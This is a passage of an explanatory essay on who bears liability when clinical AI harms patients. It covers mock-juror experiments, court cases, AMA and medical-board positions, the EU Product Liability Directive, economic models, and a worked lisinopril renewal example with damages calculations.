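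Physicians have so far risked more by following an AI's unusual advice than by ignoring it, because malpractice liability depends on whether they met the standard of care, not on whether the AI was right. The law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the possible cases in *JAMA* in 2019. A physician who gives the usual treatment is fairly safe from liability, even if the AI correctly recommended something else, while one who follows the AI away from the usual treatment risks liability if the patient is harmed as a result. They concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange advice, but they lose the benefit of the AI when the usual treatment is wrong.

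As AI becomes common, ignoring it becomes a greater legal risk for physicians. Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool. Once most careful physicians consult the AI, one who ignores it needs a good reason. Cohen told Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, that a physician who admits in court to ignoring several alerts that could have saved the patient is giving "exactly the kind of evidence you would not want" a jury to hear.

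### What mock jurors decide

In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an early test of the double bind. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a patient was harmed. The AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted it more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not judge physicians more leniently for rejecting it. Ordinary people may therefore be more tolerant of non-standard AI advice than legal doctrine suggests.

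In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the opposite kind of mistake, in which a radiologist sees nothing wrong on a scan. They asked 1,334 adults whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had not:

| What the radiologist missed | No AI | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
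| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who overrode a correct AI did about 17 points worse in one case and 14 in the other. Agreeing with a mistaken AI helped them much less, and the small differences from the group without AI could be due to chance.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, for example that half of its alarms were false. This helped the radiologist's defence, especially in the brain bleed case. A hospital that has measured its AI's false alarm rate can therefore give its doctors a better defence.

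Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's group, a radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. About 75 percent of participants sided against the radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's result already on the screen, compared with about 53 percent when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI. Reading first without the AI also makes the AI's second opinion more useful, so the legally safer habit here is probably better for patients as well.

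These experiments measure first reactions to short written cases. Real jurors hear rival experts, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The differences between groups are more informative than the percentages. They suggest that physicians who fear a lawsuit will tend to act on an AI's alarms, even when they think an alarm is false, and so patients will have more scans and biopsies.

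### The few court cases

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers look to an Alabama case about a heart screening service. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's staff ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company whose software labelled each result normal or abnormal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of a congenital heart condition different from his father's. One of the clinic's doctors testified that he believed nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before the death.

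In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court rejected a widow's negligence claim against the developer HeartWise but revived her fraud claim against the company. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* attributes the rejection to HeartWise's licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the developer escaped liability because of this licence, which is incomplete because the fraud claim was revived. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* shows that the court revived it because the widow had substantial evidence that her husband relied on what the company said about its programme. A company brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claims against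 the clinic and its two doctors, because the lower court had never properly considered them.

A developer that disclaims responsibility in its contract can still face a claim over its advertising. The case is a limited guide to modern AI, though, because the software compared results with set protocols. The court also only revived the widow's claim, which let her pursue it but did not decide it.

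Proving that a machine's failure caused an injury can be harder than proving that the machine failed. Kumar and Cornacchio (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describe *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, in which a surgical robot displayed error messages and stopped working during an operation. The surgeon finished with other equipment. The patient lost in 2010 because he had no evidence that the breakdown had caused his injuries. Kumar and Cornacchio expect causation to be even harder to prove in the current lawsuits over TruDi, an AI-assisted navigation system for sinus surgery. Patients allege that it misidentified anatomy and contributed to strokes. The patients may have to show both that the system was wrong and that its error changed what the surgeon did.

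### Keeping the physician responsible

In the spring of 2024, delegates from the country's 70 medical boards approved nonbinding guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards that put the responsibility on physicians. Under the guidance, a physician who uses AI must ensure that conclusions are accurate and be able to explain the decision, whether or not it follows the AI's advice. According to Payne, the Federation regards "failure to apply human judgment" to an AI's output as a violation of professional duty.

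Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected that this would make physicians "solely liable" and said liability should be shared. His reading goes further than the passages Payne quotes. A medical board disciplines physicians but doesn't award damages, so a physician can have a duty to explain a decision while someone else pays for the harm. Still, Ehrenfeld had reason to worry, because courts can treat professional guidance as evidence of the standard of care.

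Holding the physician solely liable is hardest to defend when someone else controls the physician's work. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a clinic that introduces an accurate AI, reduces its physicians to checking the output and gives each of them more patients, until they approve whatever the AI suggests. The clinic made the error likely, but the physician is on record as having approved the decision. As with the other "liability sinks", the risk has moved to someone with little power over it.

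Vendors also try to place responsibility on physicians through their terms of use. An opinion piece in KevinMD (2026) quotes one common disclaimer as "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." Such terms can affect how a vendor and a physician divide the cost, but they do not bind the patient.

### Liability that follows control

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published its position that liability should follow authority, information and the ability to prevent harm (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, explains that physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI would each have distinct responsibilities. The AMA does not think physicians should have to protect patients from every fault in a system they neither built nor installed.

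In the lisinopril case, the principle suggests that the other clinic, the hospital and the developer should pay, rather than the supervising physician, who never saw the request. If the physician had seen the potassium value and approved the renewal anyway, he or she would have had authority, information and the power to prevent the harm, and should pay.

The AMA also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In these clauses, one party promises to cover the other's legal costs. If a hospital has indemnified the developer, the hospital pays for a judgment against the developer, regardless of what the court decided about control. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from an insurance programme for nurses, advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification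 in their own favour, adequate insurance for the developer and the removal of disclaimers. Small hospitals will find it difficult to get these terms.

Two weeks later the AMA went further, Bettelheim reports, and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance, and organisations that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that result. One of the AMA's examples resembles the lisinopril case: an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results.

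Protection would depend largely on the meaning of "as intended". Developers usually intend physicians to review an advisory AI's output independently, so a physician who approves everything in five seconds might not qualify. If the law protected that physician anyway, it would remove a reason to be careful without giving the physician more time for review. The protection makes most sense when the AI has a fault that a proper review would not have revealed.

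### A developer that accepts liability

Some developers accept liability voluntarily. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, is the system for diabetic eye disease that the FDA authorised in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the system determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. Its developer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and has said that it takes responsibility for the diagnosis when a clinic uses the system properly. It would be hard to justify holding a family doctor responsible when the doctor cannot read retinal images and no specialist has checked the diagnosis.

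The arrangement suits a system with one task and a known error rate. In the trial of 900 people, the system missed about 13 percent of those who had the disease. If 2,000 of every 10,000 patients have the disease, it would miss about 256 of them. If 1 in 100 of the missed patients suffers an avoidable loss worth $100,000, compensation would cost about $26 per test. A company can insure against that cost and include it in the price. It is much harder to set a price for a general-purpose system that handles hundreds of tasks with unknown error rates.

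The promise also needs a clear definition of failure. If a company pays only when its system performs worse than advertised, none of the 256 patients gets anything, because 13 percent is the advertised rate. To protect patients, the promise has to cover individual errors. "Proper use" matters just as much for the lisinopril service. The developer should pay if it allowed hospitals to run the service without outside laboratory results, and the hospital should pay if it never made a connection that the developer's instructions required.

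Without such a promise, the patient has to rely on product liability, and American law is unsettled on whether clinical software counts as a product. Federal review can also block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law safety claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market through less strict review, so their developers usually lack this protection.

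### Enterprise liability with compulsory insurance

Enterprise liability makes an organisation pay for harm caused by its activity, whichever individual erred. In its strict form, the patient does not have to prove carelessness. Iong discusses a version in which a hospital cannot delegate its duty of safe care to a machine. He favours combining enterprise liability with insurance as systems become more autonomous. For a service like Doctronic's, which reaches patients at home, the enterprise would be the company that runs it.

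Holding the hospital liable appeals to patients because they can sue one organisation without working out how the software failed. The hospital can then recover part of the damages from the developer under their contract. Both have lawyers and access to the logs, so they are better placed than an injured patient to argue about the cause.

Iong notes the objection that hospitals might avoid useful AI for fear of the cost. This could happen if strict liability applied only to AI. The careful hospital's system makes 5 serious errors a year, compared with 10 for the physicians who did the work before. Suppose each error causes a loss of $1.1 million, and patients can prove negligence in 2 of the physicians' 10 errors. The hospital would pay $5.5 million a year if it used the AI and $2.2 million if it used physicians. It would save money by going back to physicians, even though they make twice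 as many serious errors. A legislature can avoid this by applying strict liability to all renewals, whoever makes them.

Compulsory insurance prevents a start-up from going bankrupt and leaving injured patients with nothing, but only if insurers are willing to sell it. Kumar and Cornacchio report that some insurers are narrowing their cover for AI, adding exclusions or leaving parts of the market. Losses are hard to predict when one fault can injure many patients, so a state that requires insurance may need a shared fund for companies that cannot buy enough cover.

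### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products even if it was not careless. Older products remain under the old rules, although a substantially updated product can count as new.

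A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use and, for AI, any ability to keep learning after release. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, point out that this definition could lead to disputes, because a developer could argue that an algorithm that misses a tumour performs poorly but is not unsafe. That argument seems weak for a system that prescribes drugs, because poor performance is what makes such a system dangerous.

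The old rules rarely helped patients. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. Lawsuits were expensive, especially over complicated technology. The new directive tries to make suing easier in two ways. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it.

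Manufacturers can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would not work for the lisinopril service, because doctors have long known that the drug can raise potassium. Manufacturers also remain responsible for faults caused by updates they control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

The directive does not generally cover hospitals or doctors, unless a hospital modifies a product so much that it counts as the manufacturer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect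 of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for installing or supervising AI badly must therefore rely on national law, which varies widely.

### A model of liability and explanations

Wei and colleagues also built a simple economic model of how liability could change physicians' behaviour. They compared an opaque AI, which they call an "Oracle", with an "AI Colleague" that explains its conclusions as well as a doctor would. The model uses hypothetical costs and no data from real physicians.

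Suppose the Oracle is right with probability *p*. A physician who rejects correct advice bears the full cost of liability, *L*. A physician who follows wrong advice bears only a share *s* of it, and the manufacturer pays the rest. The expected costs are

- following the AI: (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L*
- rejecting the AI: *p* × *L*

Following the AI's recommendation costs a physician less on average than rejecting it whenever *p*, the probability that the AI is right, is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the physician's share of the liability for following a wrong recommendation. If the physician and the manufacturer split that liability equally, the AI has to be right only a little more than a third of the time. With the same split, 70 percent accuracy and liability of $100,000, following costs the physician $15,000 on average and rejecting costs $70,000. Wei and colleagues conclude that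 physicians will agree with an opaque AI to protect themselves, and consider this a new form of defensive medicine.

For the AI Colleague, they assume that physicians bear all the liability for wrong decisions because they could have checked the reasoning. A physician can agree with everything or assess each case. Let *E* be how well the AI explains itself and *k* the physician's diligence, each with a maximum of 1. The physician catches a share *k* × *p* × *E* of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects a share (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*) of its correct answers. Assessing each case is then cheaper when

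*k* > (1 − *pE*) / [(1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*]

If the explanation is perfect, the threshold is 0.5, so even a moderately diligent physician does better by thinking independently. With 70 percent accuracy and *E* at 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.81. Wei and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider explanations as well as accuracy when certifying diagnostic AI.

The result is more fragile than this recommendation suggests. If the AI is 99 percent accurate and its explanations are very good but not perfect (*E* = 0.9), the threshold is about 0.92. All but the most diligent physicians would then reduce their liability by agreeing with the AI every time. The model also assumes that physicians catch a larger share of errors as the AI becomes more accurate, but people usually get worse at spotting things as they become rarer. In the dermatology experiment, convincing sources led physicians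 to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

The model is more useful as a warning about developers' incentives. If explanations move liability to physicians, a developer gains by adding them whether or not they help anyone find errors. Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer solely responsible when an explanation misrepresents how the system reached its conclusion and a diligent physician could not have noticed the problem. This limit is sensible, but the patient or physician would need an audit to prove the misrepresentation.

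### The lisinopril case under each rule

Suppose the lisinopril patient survives the collapse with permanent injuries. Medical bills and lost earnings come to $200,000, and a jury values the pain and the loss of a normal life at $900,000, so full compensation is $1.1 million. Some states cap damages for pain and loss of a normal life, called non-economic damages, in malpractice cases. Under the $250,000 cap that California used from 1975 to 2022, the patient would receive $450,000.

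Every rule requires the patient to prove causation. The defendants will argue that the potassium level was already dangerous before the renewal. The patient can reply that if the system had stopped because there was no recent result, someone would have found the level of 6.4 and treated it. If experts agree that the chance of a collapse was 60 percent with the renewal and would have been 20 percent without it, the renewal accounts for two-thirds of the risk, which satisfies the usual test of "more likely than not". If the chance without it would have been 35 percent, the renewal accounts for only 42 percent of the risk, and the patient would normally get nothing. Many states instead allow compensation for the lost chance, which in this second case would be 25 percent of $1.1 million, or $275,000.

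The table assumes that the patient proves causation and that the defendants can pay:

| Rule | Whom the patient sues | What else the patient must prove | No cap | $250,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician responsible | The supervising physician | A duty to this patient and careless approval or supervision | $1.1 million, or nothing if the claim fails | $450,000, or nothing |
| Hospital negligence | The hospital | A careful hospital would have connected the records or excluded lisinopril | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
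| Liability follows control | The other clinic, the hospital and the developer | What each of them did wrong | $1.1 million | $675,000 |
| Developer liability | The developer | The system failed in its intended use | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Strict enterprise liability | The hospital | Nothing | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| EU directive | The developer | A defect, with help from disclosure and presumptions | $1.1 million | Depends on national law |

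The claim against the physician is the weakest, because the physician never saw the request and might not owe this patient a duty. It would be stronger if the physician had approved the order from a screen that showed no potassium result. Even then, the last $100,000 might be hard to collect, because many physicians carry insurance of $1 million per claim.

The patient has a better claim against the hospital. The Milbank Memorial Fund suggests that courts could extend a hospital's duty to check doctors' credentials to include properly assessing AI systems. But the hospital will blame the other clinic, which left a dangerous result unreported for six days. That clinic is an obvious defendant under ordinary malpractice law, and a patient who sues only over the AI might miss the easiest claim.

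Suppose liability follows control and a jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to the clinic, 35 percent to the hospital and 25 percent to the developer. Their shares of the $1.1 million in damages are $440,000, $385,000 and $275,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the amount the patient can collect depends on the state. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1.1 million from the clinic and the hospital. In states such as Utah, where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient gets $825,000.

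The developer matters even more under a cap, because malpractice caps usually protect health care providers but not product makers. In the shared case, the cap would reduce the clinic and hospital's combined non-economic damages from $675,000 to $250,000, but the developer would still owe its $225,000. With the $200,000 in economic losses, the patient would get $675,000. If the cap covered the developer too, as the Cicero bill's cap would for a company with a provisional licence, the patient would get $450,000. The European row uses the same value for pain as the American case, but European courts usually award much less.

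American malpractice lawyers commonly take about a third of the award, and expert witnesses might cost $80,000. The patient would keep about $650,000 of the $1.1 million award, but only $220,000 of the capped $450,000 award, which is barely more than the economic losses. A lawyer with a 40 percent chance of winning the capped case could expect about $60,000 in fees while risking $80,000 in costs, and might turn the patient away. Strict enterprise liability would help even if the award were no larger, because the lawyer would not need experts to show what a careful hospital would have done.

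### Incentives to test, monitor and override

Liability rules also affect how many patients suffer such injuries. Suppose connecting the laboratory records costs $500,000, lasts five years and prevents one injury like this each year. The connection is worth making, because it costs $100,000 a year and prevents an annual loss of $1.1 million. But a hospital that considers only its own costs will compare the $100,000 with what it expects to pay injured patients.

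If only 1 in 10 injured patients can prove negligence, the hospital expects to pay $110,000 a year, just enough to justify connecting the records. A $250,000 cap reduces this to $45,000, so the hospital saves money by leaving them unconnected. If 6 in 10 patients succeed under strict enterprise liability, the hospital expects to pay $660,000 without the cap and $270,000 with it, so it has a reason to connect the records either way. These success rates are invented, but the example shows that making claims easier to prove can matter more than raising the awards.

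The rules also differ in whom they push to act:

| Rule | Testing before use | Monitoring afterwards | Overriding the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician responsible | Weak, because the hospital and the developer pay little | Weak, for the same reason | Strong, but towards whatever looks safest in court |
| Hospital negligence | Strong if patients can prove carelessness | Mixed, because monitoring also creates evidence | Depends on the time and information the hospital provides |
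| Liability follows control | Moderate, because each party bears part of the cost | Moderate, with a temptation to leave it to others | Strong for physicians who have the information |
| Developer liability | Strong for the software, weak for local connections | Strong if hospitals share their results | Weak for a hospital that pays nothing |
| Strict enterprise liability | Strong | Strong, because ignorance is no defence | Strong where review prevents harm |
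| EU directive | Strong for the developer | Strong while the developer controls updates | Little changed, because national malpractice law still applies |

Negligence and strict liability differ most in how they affect the incentive to monitor. Under a negligence rule, a hospital that finds 40 lisinopril renewals without potassium results has produced evidence against itself unless it acts quickly. Under strict liability, the hospital pays for the injuries whether or not it knew about the problem, so it gains by finding out early. A developer that has accepted liability also gains by finding out early, but it needs the hospital to tell it what happened to patients after their renewals.

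Strict enterprise liability could also improve decisions about human review if it covers harm from refusals as well as approvals. If the hospital pays only when a renewal injures someone, it will prefer a cautious system that refuses too many patients, and those who have strokes after losing their treatment will get no compensation. If it pays for both, it has a reason to keep physicians reviewing renewals only where their review prevents more harm than it causes. Harm from a refusal is hard to prove, though, because a patient who has a stroke without the drug might also have had one with it.
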